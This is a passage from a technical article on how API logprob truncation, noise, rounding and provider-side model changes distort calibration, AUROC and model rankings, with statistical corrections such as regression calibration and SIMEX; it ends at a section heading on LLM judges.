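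Chauvin and colleagues looked for drift of this kind at 189 endpoints from 10 providers. Every hour for more than four months, they sent the letter "x" and recorded the logprobs of the first output token. They compared each token's average logprob over 24 requests with its average over the next 24, then averaged the absolute differences across tokens. They flagged a change if this figure was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, whose users might expect to know exactly what they are using.

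No provider confirmed any of the 37 flagged changes. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, and xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Such a strict rule probably produces few false alarms, but it would have missed smaller changes, since a difference of 1.0 means the typical listed probability has changed by a factor of about 2.7. The lack of flagged changes at OpenAI's 19 endpoints is therefore weak evidence that its models stayed exactly the same.

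An evaluator can use a more sensitive version of this test, which Chauvin and colleagues validated on models they had altered themselves. The evaluator sends a short prompt ten times before the evaluation and ten times after it, and computes the same mean difference between the two groups. The evaluator then repeatedly splits the 20 responses at random into two groups of ten and recalculates the difference each time. If very few of these differences are as large as the real one, the model has probably changed. When comparing two models, alternating requests between them also helps, so that a change partway through does not coincide with the switch from one model to the other.

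Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) describe a similar method for APIs without logprobs in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*. They search for prompts on which two tokens are so nearly tied for first place that a model outputs sometimes one and sometimes the other, even at temperature zero. A slight change to the model breaks the tie, and one of the tokens stops appearing. They monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found 8 lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of them, recording that on January 29 the company began redirecting requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model with 14 billion parameters. The 8 changes amount to about 2.4 per endpoint per year, nearly three times the rate in the logprob study, but the endpoints and thresholds were different. At either rate, an evaluation that lasts several months has a substantial risk of spanning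 a change.

A provider could also add noise to its logprobs on purpose to make its model harder to copy. *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs* (Chauvin et al.) mentions the theft of frontier models as a threat that logprobs might aggravate. A thief could average the noise away if it were new on every request, so a provider might tie it to the prompt, giving the same request the same error every time. An evaluator who repeated requests would then see no variation and wrongly conclude that there was no noise. Stored responses would create the same impression, and the paper mentions them as a way for a provider to hide changes to a model.

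### Why noise makes a calibrated model look overconfident

Suppose that the reported score is the true score plus a random error, $R=S+e$. The error averages zero at every value of $S$ and has no connection with whether the answer is right. As before, $Y$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. If a model is perfectly calibrated, a straight line fitted to $Y$ as a function of $S$ has a slope of 1. The evaluator can only fit a line to $R$, and its slope is

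$$\beta=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(Y,R)}{\mathrm{Var}(R)}=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(Y,S)+\mathrm{Cov}(Y,e)}{\mathrm{Var}(S)+\mathrm{Var}(e)}$$

The error is unrelated to correctness, so $\mathrm{Cov}(Y,e)$ is zero. Perfect calibration means that the average of $Y$ at each value of $S$ is $S$ itself, so $\mathrm{Cov}(Y,S)$ equals $\mathrm{Var}(S)$. The slope of the fitted line is therefore

$$\beta=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(S)}{\mathrm{Var}(S)+\mathrm{Var}(e)}$$

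Any noise in the reported scores makes the slope from regressing true scores on reported scores less than 1. The items with the highest reported scores include a disproportionate number whose errors happened to be positive, so their true scores are lower on average than reported. The reverse is true of the lowest scores. The reported scores therefore look too extreme, as an overconfident forecaster's probabilities do on a reliability diagram. Statisticians call this effect attenuation or regression dilution.

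On a set of yes-or-no questions, a calibrated model's probability of "Yes" might have a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.05. If API noise has a standard deviation of 0.01, its variance is 0.0001 and the slope is 0.05/0.0501, or 0.998. No ordinary evaluation could detect the difference from 1. This noise level is also fairly pessimistic, because bell-shaped errors of that size would produce a range of about 4.5 percentage points over 50 runs, and few of the tokens in the data from Fu and colleagues varied that much.

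Now suppose the API returns no logprobs, and the evaluator asks each question ten times at temperature 1 and uses the share of "Yes" answers as the score. With $m$ independent samples, the error for a question has variance $S(1-S)/m$. The average of $S(1-S)$ over these questions is $0.5-(0.5^2+0.05)$, or 0.20, so ten samples give $\mathrm{Var}(e)=0.02$. The slope falls to 0.05/0.07, or 0.714.

If the true scores follow a Beta(2,2) distribution, a symmetrical hump between 0 and 1 with this mean and variance, we can calculate exactly how the reliability diagram would look:

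| "Yes" answers in ten samples | Reported score | Share for which "Yes" is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0 | 0.143 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.286 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.500 |
| 8 | 0.8 | 0.714 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 0.857 |

The model is perfectly calibrated, but an evaluator who saw this table would probably report that it is badly overconfident, because "Yes" is wrong one time in seven when the model appears certain of it. The error comes entirely from having only ten samples. More samples reduce the error slowly. The slope is 0.833 with 20 samples, 0.962 with 100, and 0.99 with about 400.

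Researchers nevertheless publish results based on few samples. Byun, Corbeil and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*, used 20 samples per question to measure the confidence of models that answer questions about medical images. Twenty may be enough to show a large effect, but the example above suggests it is too few to measure calibration accurately without a correction.

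Attenuation does not explain their main finding, that the models' average confidence exceeded their accuracy by 0.19 to 0.34, because errors that average zero change the slope but not the average score. However, an evaluator can raise the average by using the same samples to choose the answer and measure its frequency. If a model is equally likely to give either of two answers, the more frequent one will make up 62 percent of ten samples on average, rather than its true 50 percent. The evaluator can avoid this bias by choosing the answer from one set of samples and estimating its probability from another.

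### The same problem in weather forecasting

Weather forecasters have known about this effect for decades. They run a model several times from slightly different starting conditions and use the share of runs in which an event occurs as its probability. Spaeth and Roberts (2026), in *Ensemble size effects on conditional reliability estimates*, derive the slope formula for such forecasts and give an estimate that does not require knowing the true probabilities:

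$$\hat\beta=1-\frac{\text{average of }R(1-R)/(m-1)}{\mathrm{Var}(R)}$$

The numerator estimates the variance of the error. It has $m-1$ instead of $m$ because $R(1-R)$ is on average $(m-1)/m$ times $S(1-S)$. The formula doesn't use the outcomes, so an evaluator can calculate the slope to expect from a perfectly calibrated model before grading any answers.

Spaeth and Roberts tested the method on 200,000 artificial cases. They drew each forecast's runs and the actual weather from the same distribution, so the forecasts were perfectly reliable. The reliability diagram still became flatter as they reduced the number of runs from 250 to 11. The formula's slopes closely matched the slopes they observed when they compared forecasts with outcomes. With only 1,000 cases, the observed slopes were much less certain, and many language-model evaluations have fewer questions than that.

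They then applied the formula to real ten-run forecasts from their employer, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. The forecasts gave the probability that the average temperature four weeks ahead would be in the middle or upper third of its usual range. For the middle third, the observed slope was only 0.128, which would normally suggest that the forecasts were almost worthless as probabilities, but the formula gave the same value. For the upper third, the observed slope was 0.592 and the formula gave 0.586. The small number of runs could therefore account for nearly all of the apparent overconfidence. In a smaller set of forecasts with 100 runs each, the slope for the middle third was about 0.70.

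The two categories had such different slopes because the true probability of the middle third varied less from case to case. Two sets of test questions can differ in the same way. If the true scores in the earlier example had a variance of 0.01 instead of 0.05, ten samples would give a slope of 0.29 instead of 0.71, even though the model would be equally well calibrated on both sets.

Random variation can also distort comparisons between models, particularly when only one of them provides logprobs. An evaluator might read an older model's confidence directly from its logprobs and estimate a newer model's from ten samples. If both were perfectly calibrated, the older one would appear almost perfect and the newer one clearly overconfident. For a fair comparison, the evaluator can sample both models the same number of times, or compare each observed slope with the one the formula predicts. Equal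 sampling alone is not enough if the models' true scores vary by different amounts.

### Brier score and calibration error

The effect of noise on the Brier score is easier to remove. Expanding the square gives

$$\mathbb E[(R-Y)^2]=\mathbb E[(S-Y)^2]+2\,\mathbb E[e(S-Y)]+\mathbb E[e^2]$$

The middle term is zero because the error averages zero whatever the true score and the outcome. The last term is $\mathrm{Var}(e)$, so independent noise raises the expected Brier score by the variance of the error, whether or not the model is calibrated. In the example, API noise raises the true Brier score of 0.200 to 0.2001, and ten-answer sampling raises it to 0.220. The evaluator can correct for this by subtracting the variance, which for sampled answers is estimated by the average of $R(1-R)/(m-1)$. This correction is valid for the average over many items, but it can give a single item an impossible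 negative score.

Log loss has no such correction. An answer with a true probability of 0.05 has a 60 percent chance of not appearing in ten samples. If it doesn't appear and is the correct answer, its estimated probability is zero and the reported log loss is infinite.

Noise can also raise ECE, but the effect depends on the model's original calibration. With the Beta(2,2) scores, ten samples and a separate bin for each reported value, a perfectly calibrated model has a measured ECE of 0.063 rather than 0. An underconfident model has a reliability slope above 1, so noise can lower its ECE by flattening the line toward the diagonal.

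ECE is also biased upward even when the scores are exact, an effect that *Simple, general strategies for correcting the upward bias of calibration summaries* (2026) calls folding. Each bin's accuracy is estimated from a limited number of items, and ECE takes the absolute difference between that accuracy and the average score, so chance deviations in opposite directions add up instead of canceling. If a bin contains 25 items with a true score of 0.5, a perfectly calibrated model shows an average gap of about 0.08. Asking the same 25 questions again doesn't reduce this bias, because only more questions make the observed accuracy more precise. The bias also distorts comparisons between groups of very different sizes, since the smaller group tends to have the larger measured error.

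### Replicates

All the corrections depend on the size of the noise. The most direct way to measure it is to send each request more than once. With two scores per item, $R_1$ and $R_2$, half the average squared difference between them estimates $\mathrm{Var}(e)$. For example, if an item's two scores are 0.52 and 0.50, half their squared difference is 0.0002, and the evaluator averages this value across items. With $n$ requests per item, the evaluator calculates the variance of each item's scores, dividing by $n-1$, and averages these variances across items. Using the mean of the $n$ scores in the evaluation reduces the noise variance to $\mathrm{Var}(e)/n$.

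Two scores per item also give the corrected Brier score without a separate estimate of the noise. The corrected score is the average of $(R_1-Y)(R_2-Y)$, because the two errors are independent and cancel on average in the product.

The repeated requests must have independent errors. If an evaluator sends them all within a second, the same machine may process them in one batch, and they may share most of their error, which makes the noise look smaller than it is. Spacing them over several hours is safer, but over several weeks the differences might include drift. Sampled answers must also be independent, so the provider must generate each one anew instead of returning a stored response.

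### Regression calibration

Regression calibration replaces each noisy score with the best linear guess at the true one. Despite its name, it uses no information about which answers are correct, and it does not make the model better calibrated. The evaluator estimates $\mathrm{Var}(e)$ from replicates, calculates $\beta=1-\mathrm{Var}(e)/\mathrm{Var}(R)$, and moves every score toward the average score $\bar R$:

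$$\hat S=\bar R+\beta\,(R-\bar R)$$

With a $\beta$ of 0.714 and an average of 0.5, a reported score of 0.9 becomes 0.786. The evaluator then fits the reliability line to the new scores, which has the same effect as dividing the original slope by $\beta$. An observed slope of 0.60 becomes 0.84 after correction, so noise caused most of the apparent overconfidence but not all of it.

The correction also makes the result less certain. Dividing by 0.714 widens the slope's confidence interval by a factor of 1.4, before allowing for the uncertainty in $\beta$. To account for uncertainty in both the slope and $\beta$, the evaluator can bootstrap the questions and repeat the whole calculation, including the estimate of $\beta$, for each resampled set.

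The adjusted scores are suitable for estimating the slope but not for some other measures, such as the Brier score. In the Beta(2,2) example, their Brier score is 0.214, better than the raw scores' 0.220 but worse than the model's true 0.200. The adjustment stops the scores from being too extreme, but it cannot recover the information lost to noise. To estimate the true Brier score, the evaluator should instead subtract $\mathrm{Var}(e)$ from the raw scores' Brier score.

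Regression calibration is possible even without replicates. When there are no data to estimate the noise variance, *Sensitivity analysis for random measurement error using regression calibration and simulation-extrapolation* recommends assuming a value based on the literature or expert judgment. An evaluator who suspects that a provider adds the same error to every repetition of a prompt could try several plausible variances and report how much the conclusion changes.

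### Simulation-extrapolation

Some measures, including ECE, have no simple formula for the effect of noise. Simulation-extrapolation, or SIMEX, works by making the data noisier on purpose. The procedure, as *Measurement errors in control risk regression* describes it for medical studies, translates to token probabilities as follows:

1. Estimate the noise variance $\mathrm{Var}(e)$.
2. Add random errors to the scores so that the total noise variance is, say, 1.5, 2 and 3 times the original.
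3. Calculate the measure at each level, repeating the simulation many times and averaging the results.
4. Fit a curve to the results and extend it back to a noise variance of zero.

*A double SIMEX approach for bivariate random-effects meta-analysis of diagnostic accuracy studies* stresses that the method needs a known or accurately estimated noise variance. If the evaluator underestimates the variance, the curve stops short of the point of zero noise, so the correction is too small.

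Adding bell-shaped errors to probabilities can push them below 0 or above 1, and it ignores the fact that the noise is largest near 0.5. SIMEX can accommodate this if the simulated errors have the right form. *Regional Admixture Mapping and Structured Association Testing* recommends it for a similar problem in genetics, where the noisy variable is also a proportion. With sampled answers there is an even easier solution, which is to throw some of them away. Five samples have twice the noise variance of ten, and two have five times as much. For the calibrated model with Beta(2,2) scores and a very large number of questions, this gives:

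| Samples used | Noise variance | Reliability slope | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.714 | 0.063 |
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.556 | 0.114 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.333 | 0.200 |
| Extrapolated | 0 | 0.915 | 0.000 |
| True value | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The extrapolated values come from a quadratic curve through the three points. This curve recovers the calibration error almost perfectly but removes only about 70 percent of the bias in the slope, which the exact formula corrects better. A straight line through the first two points would give a slope of 0.873 and a calibration error of 0.012. Evaluators cannot tell from real data which curve is right, so they should try more than one and report the range.

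### Errors that need a different treatment

These corrections assume classical error, in which the reported score $R$ scatters around the true score $S$, so $R=S+e$ and $e$ is unrelated to $S$. In Berkson error, the true score scatters around the reported one, so $S=R+u$ and $u$ is unrelated to $R$. Reported scores therefore vary more than true scores under classical error and less under Berkson error.

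The type of measurement error depends on what the evaluator wants to estimate. If the target is a model's average probability over many requests, a score from one request has classical error. If the evaluator has a precise average but wants the probability that applied to one particular request, the error is Berkson error. If the target is the distribution on a particular request and the score comes from that same request, there is no noise error to correct.

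Berkson error does not flatten the reliability line. If a model is calibrated on its true scores and $u$ is related to correctness only through $S$, then the share of correct answers at a reported score of $R$ is the average of $S$ at that score, which is $R$. The slope is therefore 1, and an evaluator who divided it by 0.714 would get 1.4 and wrongly conclude that the model was underconfident. Regression calibration produces adjusted scores $\hat S$ that still contain errors, but these are Berkson errors, so they leave the slope unbiased.

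Truncation error is neither classical nor Berkson. When each answer is a single token, renormalizing a truncated list can make the preferred answer's confidence too high but never too low, so the errors do not average to zero. The errors also depend on the confidence itself. They are small when the model gives one answer a probability near 1, because little probability remains for the missing answers.

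Truncation can raise the reliability slope, which is the opposite of the effect of noise. Suppose, with a deliberately large error, that $R=S+0.1(1-S)$. A true score of 0.5 becomes 0.55, and a true score of 0.9 becomes 0.91. The reported scores are closer together than the true ones, so a calibrated model has a slope of 1.11 instead of 1, even though every score below 1 is reported too high.

Replicates do not reveal truncation error if the API omits the same tokens each time. Two requests then return the same wrong score, so the estimated noise variance is zero and the correction formulas leave the results unchanged. Truncation can also improve or worsen the Brier score, because inflating the confidence improves the score when the answer is right and worsens it when the answer is wrong. An evaluator whose data contain both noise and truncation error should use replicates to correct the noise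 and the probability of the last listed token to bound the effect of truncation.

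## Rankings of answers and of models

Evaluators use token probabilities to rank a model's answers by confidence and to rank models by calibration, Brier score or entropy. A model's answers stay in the same order if the same rule inflates all their scores. Comparisons between models are less robust because one provider may distort its scores more than another.

### Distortions that change the order of answers

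AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so any strictly increasing transformation leaves it unchanged. Converting probabilities to logprobs has no effect, and neither does the earlier rule $R=S+0.1(1-S)$. In *Non-differential measurement error does not always bias diagnostic likelihood ratios*, a simulation study of medical tests, shifting every result equally had little or no effect on AUROC, while random error pulled it toward 0.5.

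Renormalizing a truncated list can change the ranking of items, because it raises confidence by an amount that depends on how much answer probability is missing from each item. Suppose the API returns two answers with probabilities 0.60 and 0.30 and omits others with a total probability of 0.01. Renormalizing raises the confidence from its true value of 0.659 to 0.667, which moves the item above one whose true and reported confidence are both 0.662. Only items with nearly equal scores can change places this way.

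Rounding the final score can tie two items but never reverse their order, whereas rounding each logit separately before computing the score can do both. Suppose items are ranked by the logit for "Yes" minus the logit for "No", and logits are rounded to the nearest 0.125. If the first item has logits of 20.06 and 19.99, both become 20, so the gap of 0.07 disappears. If the second has logits of 20.07 and 20.05, they become 20.125 and 20, so the gap grows from 0.02 to 0.125. The second item now ranks above the first.

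The cost of a tie depends on how informative the order was before. Suppose rounding merges a group of $n_+$ correct and $n_-$ incorrect items, and that the original scores had an AUROC of $A_g$ within the group. Each pair of one correct and one incorrect item now counts as half, so the overall AUROC changes by

$$-\frac{n_+n_-}{N_+N_-}\left(A_g-\tfrac12\right)$$

On a test with 800 correct and 200 incorrect answers, tying a group of 90 correct and 10 incorrect answers that had an $A_g$ of 0.7 lowers AUROC by only 0.001. If the order within the group was no better than chance, the tie doesn't lower AUROC at all.

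### One default value for missing items

Evaluators often give the same default score to every item whose answer tokens are missing from the list. This ties the items with each other and also moves them all to one place in the ranking. Let $f_+$ and $f_-$ be the shares of correct and incorrect items that are missing, and $A$ the AUROC among the rest. Let $u$ be the share of returned incorrect items that score below the default, and $v$ the share of returned correct items that score above it. If no returned item scores exactly the default, then

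$$\mathrm{AUROC}=(1-f_+)(1-f_-)A+f_+(1-f_-)u+(1-f_+)f_-v+\tfrac12 f_+f_-$$

Suppose a model tends to start with other words when it is unsure, so that 20 percent of its incorrect answers are missing but only 2 percent of its correct ones. Let $A$ be 0.80, and suppose that 60 percent of the returned incorrect answers score below 0.5 and 80 percent of the returned correct ones score above it.

| Treatment of missing items | AUROC |
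|---|---|
| Score of 0 | 0.825 |
| Score of 0.5 | 0.796 |
| Score of 1 | 0.645 |
| Discard | 0.800 |

A default of 0 produces the highest figure, 0.825, because a missing answer is itself a sign of error. That may be useful to a company looking for mistakes, but the figure partly measures how the model opens its answers. A second model that always opens with a label would get no such advantage from the same default.

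### The loss from noise

For two normal distributions, the loss from noise has a simple formula. Suppose the scores of correct answers have mean $\mu_1$, those of incorrect answers have mean $\mu_0$, and both have variance $\sigma^2$. The difference between a random correct score and a random incorrect one has mean $\mu_1-\mu_0$ and variance $2\sigma^2$. AUROC is the chance that this difference is positive:

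$$A_S=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_1-\mu_0}{\sigma\sqrt2}\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Independent noise with variance $\theta^2\sigma^2$ raises the variance of the difference to $2\sigma^2(1+\theta^2)$, so the reported AUROC is

$$A_R=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(A_S)}{\sqrt{1+\theta^2}}\right)$$

If the noise variance is a quarter of the variance within each class, a true AUROC of 0.80 becomes $\Phi(0.842/1.118)$, or 0.774.

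Ordinary API noise is much smaller. If its standard deviation is 0.01 and the scores have a within-class variance of 0.04, it would lower an AUROC of 0.80 by about 0.0003. Estimating probabilities from repeated answers lowers the AUROC far more. In the earlier example with Beta(2,2) scores, the exact probability of "Yes" separates questions whose answer is "Yes" from the others with an AUROC of 0.757, while the share of "Yes" in ten samples has an AUROC of only 0.716. The formula predicts 0.715 for ten samples, even though neither the scores nor the errors are normal.

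*How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses AUROC rather than ECE partly because agreement among $K$ samples is a coarse measure whose precision depends on $K$. AUROC removes the need for a common scale, but the coarseness still affects it because $K$ samples allow at most $K+1$ different scores.

Evaluators can reverse the formula by multiplying $\Phi^{-1}(A_R)$ by $\sqrt{1+\theta^2}$, with $\theta^2$ estimated from repeated requests. Rosner, Tworoger and Qiu (2015) credit the formula to Faraggi and, in *Correcting AUC for Measurement Error*, extend it to skewed data by working with ranks. The extension matters for language models because their scores are often very far from normally distributed. Rosner and colleagues tested whether a urinary marker of painkiller use could identify poor kidney function in 1,209 Swiss women. Three measurements per woman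 showed that much of the variation was error. The correction raised AUROC from 0.589 to 0.618 and widened the 95 percent confidence interval from 0.537–0.640 to 0.549–0.684.

### Thresholds and review budgets

In *Auditing the Judge*, three models judged their own solutions to problems from GSM8K (school mathematics) and MATH (harder problems). Their YES probabilities show how uneven such scores can be.

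| Model and dataset | Items | Distinct scores | Largest tie | Within 0.02 of 0 or 1 | AUROC | AUROC from verdict alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, GSM8K | 1,319 | 144 | 64 | 96% | 0.848 | 0.703 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 1,319 | 137 | 58 | 96% | 0.873 | 0.582 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 1,307 | 688 | 17 | 75% | 0.697 | 0.545 |
| Gemma 3 12B, MATH | 4,883 | 418 | 173 | 95% | 0.822 | 0.602 |
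| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH | 4,949 | 668 | 162 | 89% | 0.848 | 0.614 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | 4,466 | 1,686 | 74 | 68% | 0.696 | 0.522 |

Keeping only the top 20 tokens barely changed AUROC. The largest change, for Llama on GSM8K, was equivalent to about 23 pairs out of 250,000. Discarding the probabilities and keeping only the YES or NO verdict lowered AUROC far more, because it puts every item into one of two tied groups. Qwen2.5's AUROC fell by 0.29 on GSM8K, so most of its ability to rank answers came from small differences in probability among answers with the same verdict.

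This affects a company that releases an answer only if its score exceeds a fixed threshold. For Gemma on GSM8K, only 49 of the 1,319 scores lie between 0.02 and 0.98, so raising the threshold from 0.10 to 0.90 changes whether the company releases at most 49 answers. Most of the useful thresholds are very close to 0 or 1. If the company rounds probabilities to two decimals, it cannot distinguish 0.996 from 0.9999. It should store the unrounded logprobs and set the threshold in log odds, the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$, which spread out the scores near 0 and 1.

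Ties also prevent precise control over how many answers pass. The largest group of tied answers on GSM8K contains 64 of Gemma's answers, or 4.9 percent, and a threshold must accept or reject all of them together. A company with a fixed review budget can break ties at random. If reviewers can check 20 more answers and the next 56 are tied, with 6 errors among them, they will catch 2.1 of those errors on average. In the study, at most two answers were tied at the cutoff for a 5 percent budget, but up to 56 were tied at the cutoff for larger budgets.

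Transformations that leave AUROC unchanged can also change which answers pass a fixed threshold. Under the rule $R=S+0.1(1-S)$, a threshold of 0.90 admits every answer with a true score above 0.889. A company that always reviews the lowest-scoring 5 percent would review the same answers with either score.

AUROC can hide differences that matter at a particular review budget (the share of answers checked), because it gives a 5 percent budget the same weight as an 80 percent one. If $\pi$ is the share of answers that are wrong, the proportion of errors caught, averaged over all budgets from 0 to 100 percent, is $\pi/2+(1-\pi)\,\mathrm{AUROC}$. On GSM8K, Qwen2.5's YES probability had a slightly higher AUROC than a classifier trained on the model's internal activations, 0.873 against 0.858. But with a 5 percent budget, the classifier caught 40 percent of the errors and the YES probability caught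 31 percent. It therefore helps to measure the effect of truncation or rounding at the planned budget as well.

### Unequal distortion between models

When evaluators compare two models, the reported difference is

$$R_A-R_B=(S_A-S_B)+(b_A-b_B)$$

where $b$ is the bias of each model's score. A bias of 0.05 in both scores cancels, but a bias of 0.01 in only one can reverse a true difference of 0.005.

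Such biases come from the limit on logprobs, the precision of the logits, the amount of noise and the tokenizer, and providers differ in all of these. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) lists a limit of 20 logprobs per position for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and a limit of 5 for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which return logprobs only in some configurations.

An evaluator compares the entropy of two models at one position by adding up the entropy terms for the returned tokens. Model A gives its top token a probability of 0.40, and each later token has 0.6 times the probability of the one before. For Model B, the top probability is 0.35 and the factor is 0.65.

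| Tokens returned | Entropy of A (nats) | Entropy of B (nats) | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.683 | 1.850 | B |
| 20 for A, 5 for B | 1.682 | 1.385 | A |
| 5 for each | 1.353 | 1.385 | B |

B is the less certain model, but lists of unequal length make it look more certain. Cutting both lists to the smallest shared $k$ restores the right order here. However, it also makes both values much too low and shrinks the difference from 0.167 to 0.032, which noise or a small sample could more easily obscure.

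Entropy estimates from lists of equal length can still be biased by different amounts. Suppose model C gives one token 0.60 and four others 0.05 each, and spreads the remaining 0.20 evenly over 2,000 tokens. Its five-token entropy is 0.906, well below A's 1.353, but its true entropy is 2.748. Using lists of equal length works best when the models have similar amounts of missing probability, which evaluators can check by summing the returned probabilities.

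The smallest shared $k$ may also be too small to use. If one model returns only the generated token, every list must be cut to one token, and renormalized confidence is then always 1. Evaluators can publish a ranking at the shared $k$ and use the longer lists, where models provide them, to measure how much truncation changed those models' scores.

Applying the same scoring rule to every model can also affect some models more than others. *ProbabilityBench* (2026) compares 16 models on questions with known probabilities and limits every prediction to between 0.001 and 0.999 to keep the penalty finite. Of the 1,149 predictions this changed, 731 came from DeepSeek V4 Flash. If the true probability is 0.05 and a model predicts 0.0001, the limit reduces its penalty from 0.262 to 0.148 nats. The rule is reasonable, but it mostly helps models that make extreme predictions.

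*JEV versus LLMs* (2026) reports that many of GPT-6 Luna's probabilities were exactly 0 or 1 because the API leaves unlikely options off the list. JEV returns a probability for each named option directly. In single calls, Luna's calibration error was 0.145, compared with 0.071 for JEV and 0.011 for Qwen3.8-27B. The omissions may account for little of that gap, since replacing 0.99 with 1 changes a score by only 0.01. Luna matched JEV when the evaluator presented each pair of options in both orders and averaged the results, so option order probably affected this comparison more than truncation did.

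### When the data support only a partial order

If evaluators can bound each model's bias, they can work out which comparisons are certain. Suppose three models answer the same questions, and the bounds on truncation allow the following Brier scores, where lower is better:

| Model | Reported score | Largest possible change | Possible scores | Possible ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.150 | 0.002 | 0.148–0.152 | 1 or 2 |
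| B | 0.156 | 0.012 | 0.144–0.168 | 1, 2 or 3 |
| C | 0.163 | 0.002 | 0.161–0.165 | 2 or 3 |

A is better than C on these questions, because A's lowest possible score is higher than C's highest. B returns fewer logprobs, so its interval overlaps both of the others and it could come first, second or last. The data therefore support only a partial order, and a leaderboard that listed the models as A, B, C would include two unsupported comparisons, A over B and B over C.

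These intervals cover only truncation. Scores would also change with another set of questions, and this sampling error adds to the uncertainty. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) treats a pair of models as resolved only if the confidence interval for the difference in their scores excludes zero. It then gives each model a set of possible ranks, as in the table. For sampling error, the interval for the difference is a better test than whether two separate intervals overlap, because models that answer the same questions share some of the error.

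Even without distorted probabilities, many rankings are less precise than they look. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) groups models into tiers according to the uncertainty in their ranks. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, the top tier has 13 models with 80 percent intervals for each model's rank, and 29 with 99 percent intervals. If the ranking used token probabilities, including bounds on the error from truncation or rounding would widen these intervals.

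### Models without logprobs

Models that return no logprobs are often left out of logprob-based rankings. Hsiao compared logprob scores only for GPT models, although the study covers 18 models, including Claude and Gemini. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) had to depart from its preregistered plan and leave DeepSeek and o3 out of its logprob analyses. The top model in such a ranking has been compared only with other models that return logprobs, which tend to be older.

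Evaluators may also have to exclude individual questions. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026) obtained usable logprobs from only two closed models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. With one of its three prompts, it also excluded five GPT-4o mini items because "yes" or "no" was missing from the list. If different questions are excluded for each model, the models' scores are no longer based on the same test. Evaluators can compare the models on the questions that remain for all of them, but those may be unusually easy or hard.

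The alternative is to score the missing models another way. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026) picks the answer with the highest log-likelihood for open-weight models but asks closed models to write their answer. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, measured how much this choice matters by scoring eight open-weight models both ways on RedSage-Bench, a set of cybersecurity questions:

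| Model | Accuracy from written answers | Rank | Accuracy from logprobs | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 | 85.9% | 1= | 59.2% | 7 |
| Primus-Nemotron | 85.9% | 1= | 84.1% | 4 |
| RedSage-Qwen3 | 85.3% | 3 | 84.2% | 3 |
| Llama-3.3 | 85.1% | 4 | 84.8% | 2 |
| Primus-Merged | 79.0% | 5 | 73.8% | 6 |
| Foundation-Sec | 78.2% | 6 | 74.4% | 5 |
| Gemma-4 | 45.7% | 7 | 86.6% | 1 |
| GPT-OSS | 25.5% | 8 | 26.7% | 8 |

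The scores of six models changed by at most 5.2 points, but Gemma-4 rose from seventh to first and Qwen3.6 fell from joint first to seventh. Format is a likely cause. Gemma-4 often failed to write its answer in a form the scorer could read. Qwen3.6 reasons before it answers, so its first-token probabilities may be a poor guide to its final choice.

The logprob comparison could not include GPT-5.4 or Claude Sonnet 4.6. GPT-5.4 scored 90.2 percent with written answers. A leaderboard that set this score beside Gemma-4's logprob score would put Gemma-4 only 3.6 points behind, but the gap is 44.5 points when both models are scored on written answers.

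Switching between methods of measuring confidence distorts calibration rankings too. On MMLU-Pro, Karmakar and Chatterjee computed ECE from token probabilities and from the confidence that models stated in words. Stated confidence gave a higher ECE for all five main models, by 0.29 to 0.58. A model without logprobs, scored on stated confidence, would therefore look worse than models scored on token probabilities for reasons unrelated to its calibration. The order of the models also changed. Mistral-7B had the second-lowest ECE with token probabilities (0.125) but the fourth-lowest with stated confidence (0.707).

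### Measured reversals

There appears to be no published case of top-$k$ truncation or rounding of the reported values alone reversing a ranking of models. Such a reversal is unlikely for forced multiple-choice answers, because Sneiderman measured an effect of truncation on ECE that was tiny compared with the differences between models. Rankings by entropy are more vulnerable, because the errors are larger and vary more between models.

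In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) measured a reversal caused by serving software, though in accuracy rather than logprob scores. They ran five open-weight models on five serving programs and compared the results with those from a reference program. The models kept their order in 19 of 20 combinations of program and benchmark. The exception was GPQA Diamond on LMDeploy, where DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B beat Qwen3 4B by 35.86 to 35.35 percent. On the reference program, Qwen3 4B had won by 35.86 to 33.33 percent. The benchmark has 198 questions, so Qwen3 4B went from leading by five questions to trailing by one, and neither difference is good evidence that one model is better.

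Larger shifts can leave the ranking unchanged if the models are far enough apart. DeepSeek's accuracy on GSM8K, for example, varied by 16.6 points between programs. *Token Arena* (2026) also found differences between commercial hosts, with a range of 9.5 points on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, across 19 endpoints for the same model, gpt-oss-120B. A ranking of models from different hosts therefore partly reflects differences between the hosts, so evaluators should name the endpoint they tested.

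## Scores from LLM judges

When one model grades another, any distortion in the judge's token probabilities becomes an error in the other model's score. Truncation usually changes the score very little on a short grading scale. The error can be much larger if the scale is long, if missing grades are given default values, or if the evaluator reads the wrong token. The evaluator can use a sample of human ratings to correct a system's average score for these errors, but only if all the judge's scores were obtained in the same way.

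### From grade probabilities to an expected score

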